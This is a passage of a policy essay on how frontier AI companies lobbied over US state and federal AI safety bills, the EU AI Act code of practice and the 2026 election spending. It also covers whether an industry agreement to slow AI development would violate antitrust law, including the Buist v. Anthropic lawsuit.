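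Interviews can't show how much any of this changed policy. Fifteen experts named agenda-setting, but the number who named a channel doesn't measure its power, and the list they were shown may have prompted some of their answers. Wei and colleagues found that most interviewees didn't think industry had captured American AI policy, though many were uneasy about its influence. The interviews are also old; only four experts thought donations were important, but by September 2026 AI companies, executives and investors had given more than $180 million to political groups linked to the industry, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026).

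*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) agrees with the experts that technology companies have seldom lobbied in recent decades for rules to keep out competitors, but adds that large companies have often turned existing rules to their advantage. Companies' public positions on particular bills allow a more direct test.

### Four state bills

In May 2023 OpenAI's Sam Altman told a US Senate committee that the government should license the most capable models. This is close to what the exclusion argument predicts, although he also said that the rules shouldn't burden small companies. Google, by contrast, told the Commerce Department a month later that it preferred to have existing agencies regulate AI in their own fields, and opposed a "Department of AI". Both companies helped found the Frontier Model Forum that July.

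The first serious test was California's SB 1047, which legislators passed in August 2024. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write safety plans, hire outside auditors and be able to shut the models down, and the state could have sued them. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, and OpenAI argued that the federal government should regulate frontier models instead. Their opposition fits the heading-off argument much better than the idea that they wanted a law to burden small competitors. Few small companies spend $100 million on training, so this bill would have been of little use for that.

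In July, Anthropic asked the bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, to drop a proposed state agency and to bar the state from suing developers before any harm had occurred. Wiener accepted much of this. Amodei then wrote to the governor, Gavin Newsom, that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks, though he wasn't certain. Anthropic had weakened the bill, which fits the heading-off argument, but a company that only wants to stop a bill will usually keep opposing it after winning amendments. Elon Musk of xAI supported the bill, but Newsom vetoed it.

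SB 53, which Wiener wrote the following year, left out the audits and relied mainly on disclosure. Anthropic endorsed it three weeks before Newsom signed it. OpenAI had urged Newsom to treat companies as complying with California's rules if they had signed the European Union's code of practice or an agreement with a federal agency. This would have let OpenAI meet state requirements through commitments it had made elsewhere. Two trade groups, the Chamber of Progress and the Consumer Technology Association, lobbied against the bill. Meta called the law a positive step after Newsom signed it, which is weak evidence of support because the praise could no longer affect whether the bill passed.

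New York legislators passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Anthropic's Jack Clark complained that the state could impose multimillion-dollar fines for minor technical breaches, which he called a risk to smaller companies. His complaint doesn't fit the claim that Anthropic wants to burden those companies. Governor Kathy Hochul cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million and signed the act in December. Anthropic and OpenAI both expressed support.

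By the time Illinois legislators took up SB 315 in 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were willing to endorse a state law that required outside audits. OpenAI had opposed a bill with the same requirement two years earlier. Since then, California and New York had passed laws, so opposing a third would not have kept OpenAI free of state regulation. The major developers had also built most of the testing programmes that such laws require, so the cost of complying had fallen.

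Two other California proposals dealt with auditors. SB 813, as introduced in 2025, offered a developer a defence against some lawsuits if a private body had certified its model. AB 1405 proposed a state register of AI auditors. A company might support a bill like SB 813 because it wants outside scrutiny or because it wants protection from lawsuits by people its model has injured, so its support wouldn't show whether it is careful or evasive.

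| Measure | For, or mostly for | Against, or sought to limit it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 (2024) | Musk; Anthropic, cautiously, after amendments | OpenAI, Google, Meta, Andreessen Horowitz | Governor vetoed it |
| California SB 53 (2025) | Anthropic; Meta after signing | OpenAI sought other ways to comply; Chamber of Progress and Consumer Technology Association opposed it | Law |
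| New York RAISE Act (2025) | Anthropic and OpenAI, after the governor's changes | Anthropic criticised the first version; Andreessen Horowitz opposed the act | Law, in force from January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 (2026) | Anthropic, OpenAI | Andreessen Horowitz's network | Law |
| Federal FRONTIER Act (2026) | OpenAI, for its outside audits only | Critics of its limits on state law | Sponsor rewriting it |
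| Ten-year ban on state AI laws (2025) | Lobbyists for Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft | Anthropic | Senate removed it, 99 to 1 |

### Whether federal law should override state law

As states began to pass AI laws, much of the industry asked Congress for a federal law to override them. In March 2025 OpenAI, a Forum member, asked the Trump administration to exempt developers from state rules if they voluntarily cooperated with the federal government. The House then passed a ten-year ban on most state regulation of AI as part of a budget bill. The Financial Times reported in June that lobbyists for four other members, Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta, were pressing the Senate to agree. Amodei, whose company Anthropic also belonged to the Forum, argued against the ban in the New York Times, calling ten years far too long.

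The ban is the best evidence for the heading-off argument, because it would have blocked state laws without replacing them with a federal safety law. The Senate removed it almost unanimously. President Trump later tried to achieve some of the same effect by executive order, telling the Justice Department to challenge state laws in court and withholding some broadband funds from states with "onerous" laws.

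The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta, estimates that a federal override of state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), about $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue that CCIA expects from faster AI adoption, and the estimate rests on CCIA's own assumptions. CCIA also asked Connecticut's governor to veto SB 5, a broad AI bill, arguing that it would fragment regulation, but he signed it.

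Companies have a legitimate complaint that AI rules are fragmented across states. CCIA counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law. Even if most of these have nothing to do with frontier safety, a company has to pay lawyers to find out which ones apply to it. This burden is heavier for small companies, so someone who worries about the exclusion argument has a reason to support a single set of national rules.

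A national rulebook can be a ceiling, which stops states from setting stricter rules, or a floor, which lets them. California gives a developer 15 days to report a critical safety incident, while New York gives it 72 hours. If Congress set a ceiling of 15 days, New Yorkers would lose their shorter deadline. With a floor of 15 days, New York could keep its 72 hours and other states could copy it. A company that wants one set of rules for convenience could accept a strict ceiling, while a company that wants to avoid strict rules will prefer a weak one.

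In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a 269-page draft that would have placed a three-year block, which Congress could renew, on state laws about how developers build models. States could still have regulated how people use AI. A safety group objected that the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that, according to Trahan's office, the draft would in effect make the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois federal.

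Obernolte and Trahan moved the safety provisions into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, in July. It covers only developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. Its duties include risk plans, incident reports and independent audits, and Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes them as tiered by the developer's size. In return, the bill would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in the same areas.

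OpenAI backed the compulsory audits in the FRONTIER Act but not the bill as a whole. It was the first time the company had supported a federal requirement of this kind, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. This support is still consistent with the argument that companies want to head off regulation. Once three large states have frontier safety laws, a company may prefer one federal audit to the risk of harsher demands from the next state. As introduced, the bill offered that exchange.

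On 19 November Trahan published an outline that turns the bill's ceiling on state laws into a floor, so stronger state laws would survive. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the new version would also require developers to disclose their use of AI systems to build new models and have that use audited. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes by the end of November, and Trahan may go ahead without him. Amodei's second essay accepts a floor. If OpenAI also supports the audits without protection from state law, that will be better evidence of what it wants than its endorsement of the original bill.

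### Industry influence in Brussels

The European Union (EU) provides a different test because it has already passed a binding law, and companies now lobby over the details. Some experts interviewed by Wei and colleagues had followed the drafting of the AI Act and described companies trying to widen an exemption for open-source models and raise the computing threshold above which a model counts as advanced. Both changes would free more developers from the strictest rules, the opposite of what we would expect if the exclusion argument were right.

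OpenAI had lobbied in the same direction. In 2022 it told EU officials that GPT-3, a forerunner of ChatGPT, was not by itself a high-risk system. Time magazine revealed this in 2023, only weeks after Altman had asked the Senate for licensing. The episode supports a remark by Wei and colleagues that many companies favour regulation in public and are much less supportive in private. It doesn't prove that Altman was insincere, since he could consistently have wanted licences for future models and light rules for existing ones.

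Smaller companies lobbied as well. Two interviewees independently mentioned Cédric O, a former French government minister who co-founded Mistral and then lobbied for a provision that would have exempted the company. Mistral wanted to escape the rules, but as a smaller developer it could claim to be defending competition.

Much of what the AI Act requires in practice depends on technical standards, because the law presumes that a company that follows the official standards complies with the corresponding legal duties. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC assigned a joint committee to write them. In January 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, published a study of whom the committee's 143 members worked for. It found that 55% represented companies or consultancies and 9% represented civil society.

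This count of participants doesn't show who won the arguments. Companies also have good reasons to take part, since engineers who build AI systems know which tests are feasible. However, standards work takes years of unpaid meetings, which Microsoft can afford much more easily than a children's charity. Ordinary lobbying has the same problem. One interviewee told Wei and colleagues that 77% of the meetings on AI that senior European Commission officials registered in 2023 were with industry.

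Corporate Europe Observatory and the German group LobbyControl made a stronger criticism in April 2025, arguing that privileged access had helped companies weaken the code of practice, which explains how developers of general-purpose models can meet their duties under the Act. Independent experts drafted the code, and almost 1,000 people and organisations took part. But model developers had their own workshops with the experts in charge, while most other participants had to submit questions online and vote on them. The two groups based their account on interviews and lobbying papers.

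The Commission had announced the workshops in advance and justified them by saying that developers would have to follow the code. That is a fair reason to consult developers, but it doesn't explain why people whom the models might harm needed less access. One change to the code fits the critics' account. A draft in March 2025 moved large-scale discrimination from the risks that developers must assess to a list of optional ones. The final code concentrates on weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation, which are also the risks that the Frontier Model Forum studies. This may be a case of the agenda-setting that the interviewees described, or the drafters may have agreed that these dangers were the gravest.

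Companies did not get everything they wanted in the finished code. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed it, but xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign, saying the code went beyond the law. Meta's refusal suggests that the code placed real requirements on companies.

### The 2026 election money

In 2025 and 2026 the disagreements between AI companies spread to American elections. Most of the money went through super PACs, political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. Super PACs have to report their donors to the Federal Election Commission (FEC), but affiliated non-profit groups can also run political ads without naming their donors.

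Leading the Future began in August 2025. It wants a single federal framework and opposes rules that "unduly constrain or delay AI development", according to Reuters' *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs* (2026). Andreessen Horowitz and its founders gave $50 million, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, gave $25 million. OpenAI says the Brockmans gave in a personal capacity.

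Public First started a few months later to oppose it. Anthropic has given $40 million in two equal donations to Public First Action, the network's non-profit arm, according to Libnanews' *Democratic primacy of 2028*. Amodei personally gave $1 million to the Public First super PAC, and several of his employees gave hundreds of thousands of dollars each, according to Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker*.

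Anthropic barred the network from spending the company's gift on elections, according to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026). The network could easily comply by funding campaigns with other donors' money. Public First Action had passed about $24 million to its three super PACs by the end of September, according to FEC records on the Transformer site. It says it had raised more than $80 million by June (Axios, *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million*, 2026), and no more than $20 million of that came from Anthropic. But if Anthropic's gift pays for the non-profit's staff and policy work, it frees other donors' money for campaigns.

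Citation Needed's *Public First* describes Anthropic as the network's main funder. Anthropic is the largest publicly named donor, but on these figures it has provided at most about 40% of the money. Most of the rest came from donors whose names are not public, even though the group wants AI companies to be more open.

| | Leading the Future network | Public First network |
|---|---|---|
| Main aim | One federal framework, with light rules | Stricter federal rules, with states free to go further |
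| Largest known donors | Andreessen Horowitz and its founders ($50 million), the Brockmans ($25 million) | Anthropic ($40 million, not for elections), Amodei ($1 million) |
| Campaign spending in FEC reports | $37.3 million by 22 November | $26.4 million by 1 December, from two of its three super PACs |
| Total spending, by wider counts | At least $54 million | More than $63 million, by its own count |
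| Congressional candidates elected | 41 of 48 | 10 of 17 |

The FEC figures for the first network come from Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, and those for the second come from Transformer's *Jobs and Democracy PAC* and *Defending Our Values PAC*. The wider totals and the results are from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. The totals are higher than the filings, probably because they include state elections, general advertising about AI and other costs that super PACs don't report as spending for or against a federal candidate.

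Leading the Future and its affiliates said that they had raised $125 million in 2025 and began 2026 with $70 million in cash, NOTUS reported. The main super PAC had $39.3 million in cash on 1 January, according to an FEC filing (2026). Affiliated groups or the non-profit arm may have held some of the difference. Up to 14 October, the super PAC had received $76 million in total and paid out $52 million, of which $47 million went to other committees. Adding those transfers to what the other committees spent would count the same dollars twice.

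The two networks fought hardest over Alex Bores, the state legislator who wrote the RAISE Act, when he ran for Congress in Manhattan. Leading the Future's Democratic arm spent $8.2 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. He lost the Democratic primary in June. Any legislator considering a similar bill would have noticed, and deterring them may have mattered more to Leading the Future than the seat. The crypto industry had used the same method in 2024.

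The victory may have had drawbacks, however. Brockman dropped a plan to give another $25 million after strong objections from OpenAI employees. He told staff that the matter had become "so much of a distraction", according to Stan (2026), in *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation*. Sledge found that AI super PACs put only 5% of their direct spending into contested general election races, which suggests that they feared their support would hurt candidates. Leading the Future's high success rate therefore means little, since many of its candidates had safe seats. It spent heavily on the Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina, and she lost.

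Public First's winners included Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53, and Manny Rutinel, an architect of Colorado's AI law. Wiener's bills spared small developers, whereas the Colorado law, as passed in 2024, also covers ordinary businesses that use AI to make decisions about jobs or loans. A sceptic could therefore cite Rutinel as evidence for the exclusion argument. But he was one of 17 candidates, and the businesses his law affects are mostly Anthropic's potential customers, not its competitors.

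Meta has mostly worked separately. In 2025 it set up its own committees to influence state elections, and these committees don't appear in federal filings. *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections*, an anonymous tracker, had found $1.9 million of Meta's spending by June 2026, but the company had committed tens of millions.

Blocking a law takes less political support than passing one. Most bills need 60 of the 100 votes in the Senate, as Leading the Future's spokesman pointed out after the election. Democrats will have 56 seats in January, so even if they all backed an AI safety law, they would need four Republicans and the president's signature. Leading the Future needs only 41 senators to block a bill. Public First is already planning for a longer campaign. A memo described in *Anthropic готовит политическую кампанию против Big Tech перед выборами в США* (2026) sets out its aims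 for 2027, which include federal laws that leave states free to regulate.

### Which prediction fits which company

Meta fits the heading-off argument best. It opposed SB 1047, refused to sign the European code and paid for campaigns in state elections, and Zuckerberg argued against a national regulator. Amazon, Google and Microsoft have been less outspoken, but all three reportedly wanted the ten-year ban on state laws. Google has since moved towards regulation, though the body that Demis Hassabis proposed in 2026 would belong largely to the industry. The trade associations also fit the argument. They have opposed state bills year after year, including mild ones, and members can use them to oppose a bill without attacking it under their own names.

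OpenAI's position has changed the most. In 2023 it asked for licensing, the closest any of these companies has publicly come to what the exclusion argument predicts. Over the next two years it opposed SB 1047 and asked for relief from state laws, and in 2025 Altman told the Senate that requiring government approval before a release would be disastrous. Since early 2026 it has endorsed mandatory audits in Illinois and in Congress. If its real aim had been to shut out competitors, it would hardly have spent two years fighting the kind of approval it had once requested. The simplest explanation is that OpenAI supports roughly as much regulation as it expects to get anyway, adjusted somewhat for what its staff and the public will tolerate.

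Neither prediction fits Anthropic well. It has supported binding rules more consistently than any other member of the Forum, and nearly all the laws it has endorsed exempt small developers. But it has also asked for weaker enforcement before giving its support, and its leaked draft bill would have displaced some state laws, both of which fit the heading-off argument. If David Sacks is right that it lobbied for a low computing threshold, that would fit the exclusion argument. On balance, its record suggests that it wants regulation it can comfortably live with, which may be less than the danger requires even if its concern is sincere.

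The exclusion argument better explains the opponents. If it is right, investors in start-ups should fight rules that would burden start-ups, and Andreessen Horowitz has fought hard. But the firm has also opposed laws that apply only to the largest developers. It may fear that the thresholds will later be lowered to include start-ups, but it may also be protecting OpenAI, a large developer in which it invests.

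These disagreements also make it hard to believe that the Frontier Model Forum is a front for joint lobbying. Its members took opposite sides on SB 1047, on the ban on state laws and on the European code. In the Bores primary, the president of one member company and the chief executive of another financed rival campaigns. The Forum has probably found it easy to keep its promise not to lobby, because its members could not have agreed on what to ask for.

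## Whether agreeing to slow down is safety cooperation or a cartel

On 12 September 2026, the heads of four frontier AI developers endorsed the idea that the industry should develop AI more slowly. Six days later, four of their customers sued them for it. An agreement to slow down would give researchers more time to make models safe. It would also spare the developers the expense of trying to outdo each other, and competition law exists partly to stop competitors from agreeing to avoid that expense.

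### Why competitors may not agree to produce less

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law since 1890, forbids agreements among competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. If all the bakers in a town agree to bake less bread, customers pay more for it, just as they would if the bakers had agreed to raise the price. Courts therefore treat an agreement to restrict output much like an agreement to fix prices.

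Suppose, with invented numbers, that two AI companies each spend $1 billion on a new model every three months because neither dares to fall behind. If they agree to release one every six months instead, each saves $2 billion a year and loses no customers to the other. Subscribers pay the same price but use an older model for part of the year. Safety researchers get six months with each model instead of three, which might benefit the public far more than the delay hurts subscribers. But the companies save the $2 billion whether or not anyone uses the extra time for safety research.

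American courts condemn some agreements outright, or "per se", including agreements to fix prices, rig bids, divide up customers or restrict output. A plaintiff has to prove that the companies made the agreement, but not that it damaged the market. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), for example, oil companies had bought up surplus petrol to support its price, and the Supreme Court refused to consider whether the resulting price was reasonable.

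Judges weigh most other agreements under the "rule of reason". The plaintiff first has to show that an agreement harms competition. The companies can then show that it also benefits competition, and the plaintiff can reply that the companies could have achieved those benefits in a less restrictive way.

A restriction that would be illegal by itself may be lawful if it is a necessary part of a useful joint project. Lawyers call this an ancillary restraint. For example, two developers who build a safety test together can agree not to publish the questions. A "naked" restriction is one with no such project. The law firm Holland & Knight thinks hardly any safety justification could save an agreement to slow development if a court classified it as naked.

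### The engineers who refused to compete on price

The Supreme Court considered a safety defence in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The Society's code of ethics barred members from quoting a price until a client had chosen an engineer, so clients could not compare prices. The Society argued that engineers who competed on price would do hasty, inferior work, and that people would die when buildings and bridges failed.

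The Court held that it did not matter whether this was true. Companies cannot defend a restriction, even under the rule of reason, by relying on "the assumption that competition itself is unreasonable." The Court pointed out that cars, drugs and aircraft parts can all cause serious harm if badly made, and said an exception for dangerous products would in effect repeal the Sherman Act.

This is a serious problem for anyone who wants AI companies to agree privately to slow down, since the usual reason for such an agreement is that competition makes them careless. The Court was already dealing with danger to people who weren't customers, though on a much smaller scale, because a falling bridge also kills people who didn't hire the engineer. That weakens the defense that AI is different because it endangers people who never bought it.

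The Court took a similar view in 1990 of lawyers in Washington, DC, who represented poor defendants and together refused new cases until the city paid them more. The lawyers argued that better pay would give their clients a better defence, but the Court still condemned the boycott outright.

*Professional Engineers* allows several kinds of safety work. An engineer could still refuse to quote a price if he made that decision independently. The Court also accepted that a profession's ethical rules might regulate and promote competition, so it did not reject every joint standard. For instance, a common method of testing bridge designs might help clients compare engineers, whereas a ban on quoting prices stopped them from doing so. Congress can also make exceptions to antitrust law.

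The decision offers less guidance on a narrow restriction aimed at a danger that companies can demonstrate. The Society's ban applied regardless of how complicated the project was or how experienced the client was. A rule that delayed only models that had failed a specific test would be easier to defend, but the opinion doesn't guarantee that a court would uphold it.

### How car makers agreed not to improve

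In the 1950s, American car makers began working together on exhaust pollution controls. They agreed to share their patents royalty-free, which should have helped every company adopt a good device quickly. But it also meant that a company gained little by inventing one first.

In January 1969 the Justice Department sued General Motors, Ford, Chrysler, American Motors and their trade association, alleging that they had agreed to install pollution controls only on dates they all accepted. According to the complaint, in 1961 they delayed installing a fume-reducing device on cars sold outside California until the 1963 models, although they could have installed it a year earlier.

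The companies had also told California that they could not fit exhaust controls before the 1967 models. In 1964 the state approved four devices from outside suppliers, and the car makers then fitted their own to the 1966 models. They settled the case later in 1969 without admitting to breaking the law, so no court ruled on the government's account.

The European Commission ruled on a similar case in July 2021. Engineers from Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group had met regularly between 2009 and 2014 to discuss a system that cleans diesel exhaust by spraying it with a fluid called AdBlue, which helps turn harmful nitrogen oxides into nitrogen and water. Cleaning the exhaust more thoroughly uses more fluid, so the car needs a larger tank or more frequent refills.

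The companies agreed on tank sizes and on how far a car should go between refills. They also assured each other that none would clean exhaust much better than the law required, although they had the technology to do so. Volkswagen and BMW together paid about a billion dollars in fines, according to the French technology site Clubic, while Daimler escaped a fine because it had revealed the cartel. The Commission had never before punished companies for a cartel that concerned only technical development.

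The companies broke the law by agreeing to limit how clean their cars would be. The Commission accepted their engineers' joint work on a common shape for the opening for adding AdBlue, quality standards for the fluid and software to control the dose, none of which stopped a company from building a cleaner car.

Both sets of car makers faced accusations of agreeing to do less for public health, while the AI companies say they want to do more for public safety. But a minimum AI safety standard could easily become a maximum. Suppose several developers agree to test each model for at least 30 days. A company that finds a worrying result can still test for 60. If they instead agree not to test for longer than 30 days, or assure each other that they don't intend to, none of them has to worry that a more careful competitor will make it look bad.

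### Amodei's waiver and the "moat-digging" reply

In his September essay, Dario Amodei recognised that competition law might prevent the second step of his plan, in which companies would agree on safety standards and pace. He wrote that the government need not join the companies' discussions but would have to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations," as quoted in CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*.

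How narrow this is depends on what the companies could agree to. Holland & Knight notes that Amodei suggested companies coordinate on how much computing power they use for training, how they structure training runs and how they use AI to improve AI. These largely determine how good a company's next model will be and when the company can sell it.

Two days after the essay, Sam Altman said OpenAI did not intend to wait for an exemption or a new law. The next day Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, said the company had already been working on safety with Anthropic and Google for several weeks. He saw no need for a waiver to talk about safety, according to *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* in The Indian Express.

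Amodei and Lehane could both be right. Companies don't need an antitrust waiver to tell each other about a jailbreak, as members of the Frontier Model Forum already do. But they would need one, or something like it, to agree without legal risk that nobody will train a larger model before next summer. This existing cooperation therefore weakens the case for a broad exemption, but it doesn't show that companies could lawfully slow down together.

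On the day of Lehane's remarks, Federal Trade Commission (FTC) chair Andrew Ferguson told an audience at Georgetown University that everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for regulation and an exemption at the same time. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* quotes him as saying that the combination "sure sounds like moat-digging." Ferguson was giving his personal opinion and said that President Trump would set the government's AI policy.

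His worry goes beyond the familiar complaint about raising rivals' costs. Regulation could keep new companies out of the market, and an exemption could let the companies already in it stop competing with each other. Customers would then have no alternative. But if the regulation applies only to the largest developers, a smaller company can still enter and win customers by improving faster, which limits what the incumbents could gain from an agreement.

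Some smaller companies that a waiver might harm also objected. Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of Cohere, wrote that a few companies with similar commercial interests should not write the rules for AI "behind an antitrust waiver." David Sacks called the request a pretext for building a cartel, Clubic reported.

Former Biden administration officials were also sceptical. Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC, said existing law had no exemption for AI. Jonathan Kanter, who ran the Justice Department's antitrust division, said that companies didn't need to coordinate to make their products safe and that the law did not forbid legitimate safety work. His first point is hard to accept if a company that is careful alone really does lose ground to its competitors. But even if companies do need to coordinate, they shouldn't necessarily choose the terms themselves.

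Congress had considered an antitrust exemption before Amodei's essay. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators had secured a narrow one in the annual defence policy legislation earlier in the year. *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reports that by October, AI companies had approached both Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption to pursue a coordinated slowdown. If that report is right, some companies wanted considerably more than the narrow waiver Amodei had described in public.

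### What the plaintiffs claim in *Buist v. Anthropic*

Four paying subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini filed *Buist v. Anthropic* in a federal court in California on 18 September. They want to represent other paying subscribers across the country. They accuse Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (also known as xAI) of agreeing to improve competing products more slowly, which they say makes the subscriptions less valuable. Stan (2026) reports in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that they want a jury trial, an injunction and treble damages (three times the loss they prove).

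The plaintiffs treat Amodei's essay as an offer and the other executives' replies as acceptance. They rely almost entirely on public statements and press reports, and have no leaked emails or secret minutes. They also cite a July 2026 statement in which senior employees of several AI companies complained of "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development and asked the government to support a global effort, according to The Korea Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026).

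The plaintiffs argue that competitors may not "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous," which closely follows the reasoning in *Professional Engineers*. They accept that any company may slow down by itself, and they don't claim that the companies invented their safety concerns.

The plaintiffs still have to prove that the companies made an agreement. Competitors can lawfully act alike at the same time if each decides for itself, and praising an essay is not obviously a commitment to act. The companies have also behaved differently since September, with Anthropic postponing work on its next frontier model and Google releasing four new ones. If they had agreed to slow down, Google does not seem to have kept to the agreement. The plaintiffs could answer that an agreement is illegal even if some members break it.

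The companies can't rely on having spoken in public, either. In 2006 Valassis, a publisher of newspaper coupons, settled FTC charges that its chief executive had used a public call with investors to invite a competitor to stop competing on price. The FTC did not claim that the competitor accepted. It can challenge an invitation alone under a separate law, but the plaintiffs in *Buist* are suing under section 1, which requires an actual agreement.

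They also argue that the request for a waiver shows the companies knew they were taking a legal risk, and that going ahead without one shows intent. The request is weak evidence, because a careful company might ask for permission to do something that turns out to be legal. Penalising companies for asking would also discourage them from doing so. Going ahead without a waiver is stronger evidence, but only if we know what the companies did. If OpenAI, Anthropic and Google spent those weeks discussing how to isolate dangerous agents, they probably needed no permission.

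The damages might not deter companies this large. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agreement reduced the value of each subscription by $1 a month for six months, and that the class had ten million members. They would have lost $60 million, and treble damages would be $180 million, about a day's revenue for a company that takes in $65 billion a year. An injunction could matter more, because it might also make companies wary of lawful safety work.

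SpaceXAI tried to separate itself from the case and invoke arbitration. The plaintiffs urged the judge on 27 October to refuse (Koenig, 2026, *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*). On 16 November, *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026) reported that the judge had denied the request to separate. The ruling was procedural, not a finding that the companies had made an agreement or broken the law.

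By then the same four companies, along with Meta, faced a lawsuit for not slowing down enough. On 12 November four non-profits, including Public Citizen, asked a California state court to stop the companies from developing or deploying new models. They argue that the companies are endangering the public in violation of California's unfair competition law, according to Boston 25 News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*. The two lawsuits are legally compatible because, if a judge ordered every company to stop, each would be obeying a court instead of an agreement with its competitors.

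### Where the lawyers disagree

John Bergmayer, legal director of the advocacy group Public Knowledge, thinks the companies have hurt their own case by the way they describe their plan. He told Clubic that competition economists look first at whether an agreement reduces output, not at the stated reason for it. In his view, the companies should have emphasised developing safety procedures together, so that any delay to their models would have been a side effect of that work.

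David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Justice Department's antitrust division, argues that agreements to prevent a catastrophe increase output and promote competition, and that the law on ancillary restraints protects them. To illustrate the claim about output with invented numbers, suppose an industry would produce 100 units of value a year for 20 years, or 2,000 in all, but a catastrophe at the start might end it. Companies agree to a slowdown that reduces output by 5 units a year for two years. If the slowdown lowers the probability of catastrophe by five percentage points, the companies give up 10 units to save an average of 100.

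But if the slowdown lowers the probability by less than half a percentage point, it reduces expected output. Nobody can reliably estimate that reduction in probability for AI, and the companies asking a judge to accept a high estimate would be the ones that saved money by slowing down. The engineers could have made a similar argument, that collapsing bridges were bad for the construction business. Lawrence's argument is stronger when companies have identified a specific danger and need a limited time to fix it.

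Roger Alford, a law professor at Notre Dame and formerly the second most senior official in the antitrust division, warned of the opposite danger. If AI companies jointly agreed not to adopt safety measures, they could face claims that they had conspired not to improve their products, as the European car makers did. He thinks companies want an exemption because none wants to slow down alone while its competitors continue at full speed.

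Bergmayer and Lawrence disagree less than they first seem to. The ancillary restraints doctrine can protect a delay that follows from a joint safety procedure. They would probably disagree more about a promise to slow down with no testing or research attached.

A court shouldn't judge an agreement by its form alone, though. If companies first choose a six-month delay and then design a testing programme to fill it, the court should take that into account. A real testing programme also isn't a cartel just because an executive calls it "pacing."

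### Legal ways to cooperate

Companies can legally cooperate in several ways without a new antitrust exemption, though each way suits some kinds of work better than others. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that companies have more room for joint safety work than the dispute over a waiver suggests.

A 1984 law, now called the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, protects joint research. Courts must judge a qualifying project under the rule of reason, and if its members notify the government, a successful plaintiff can recover only the actual loss instead of three times as much. In 2004 Congress extended similar protection to organisations that write standards, but not to the companies that take part in them. A shared safety laboratory could probably qualify, but a promise by each member to delay its own products probably could not, because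 the act excludes most agreements about how members sell their own products.

A company that is unsure whether a project would violate antitrust law can describe it to the Justice Department and ask for a business review letter, which states whether the department currently intends to challenge it. In 2000 the department told the Electric Power Research Institute that it would not oppose a plan for energy companies to share cybersecurity information. The department and the FTC said more generally in 2014 that properly designed sharing of such information was unlikely to cause antitrust problems.

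Stanley Woodward, who now heads the antitrust division, has mentioned this statement as a possible model for AI and said that any frontier developer with a concern "would get a meeting." The department is reportedly considering new guidance. But letters and guidance only describe what federal agencies intend to do. They don't stop a state or a group of subscribers from suing, though a judge may find them persuasive.

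Government-led talks can give companies stronger protection if officials use a suitable law, such as the Defense Production Act. The act lets federal officials sponsor voluntary agreements and gives companies a defence for what they do under them. Officials have to run the meetings, and the attorney general has to find that a less restrictive agreement would not work. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used the act in 2020 to let competing suppliers coordinate medical supplies during the pandemic. Officials' encouragement alone is not enough, since the Supreme Court held in *Socony-Vacuum* that the oil companies would have gained no immunity even if government employees had known of their scheme and tacitly approved it.

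The Defense Production Act might cover an agreement to protect power grids or hospitals from rogue AI agents, but the law exists mainly to secure supplies, so it would be odd to use it for an agreement to build less capable models.

Companies can also lobby together for a law that slows them all down. The Supreme Court has held since 1961 that the Sherman Act does not prohibit competitors from petitioning the government together, even if they hope to gain from the result. Amodei's November proposals therefore carry much less antitrust risk than the voluntary coordination he proposed in September. If Congress required every frontier developer to wait 60 days before using a new model to build its successor, the companies could comply without making any agreement with each other.

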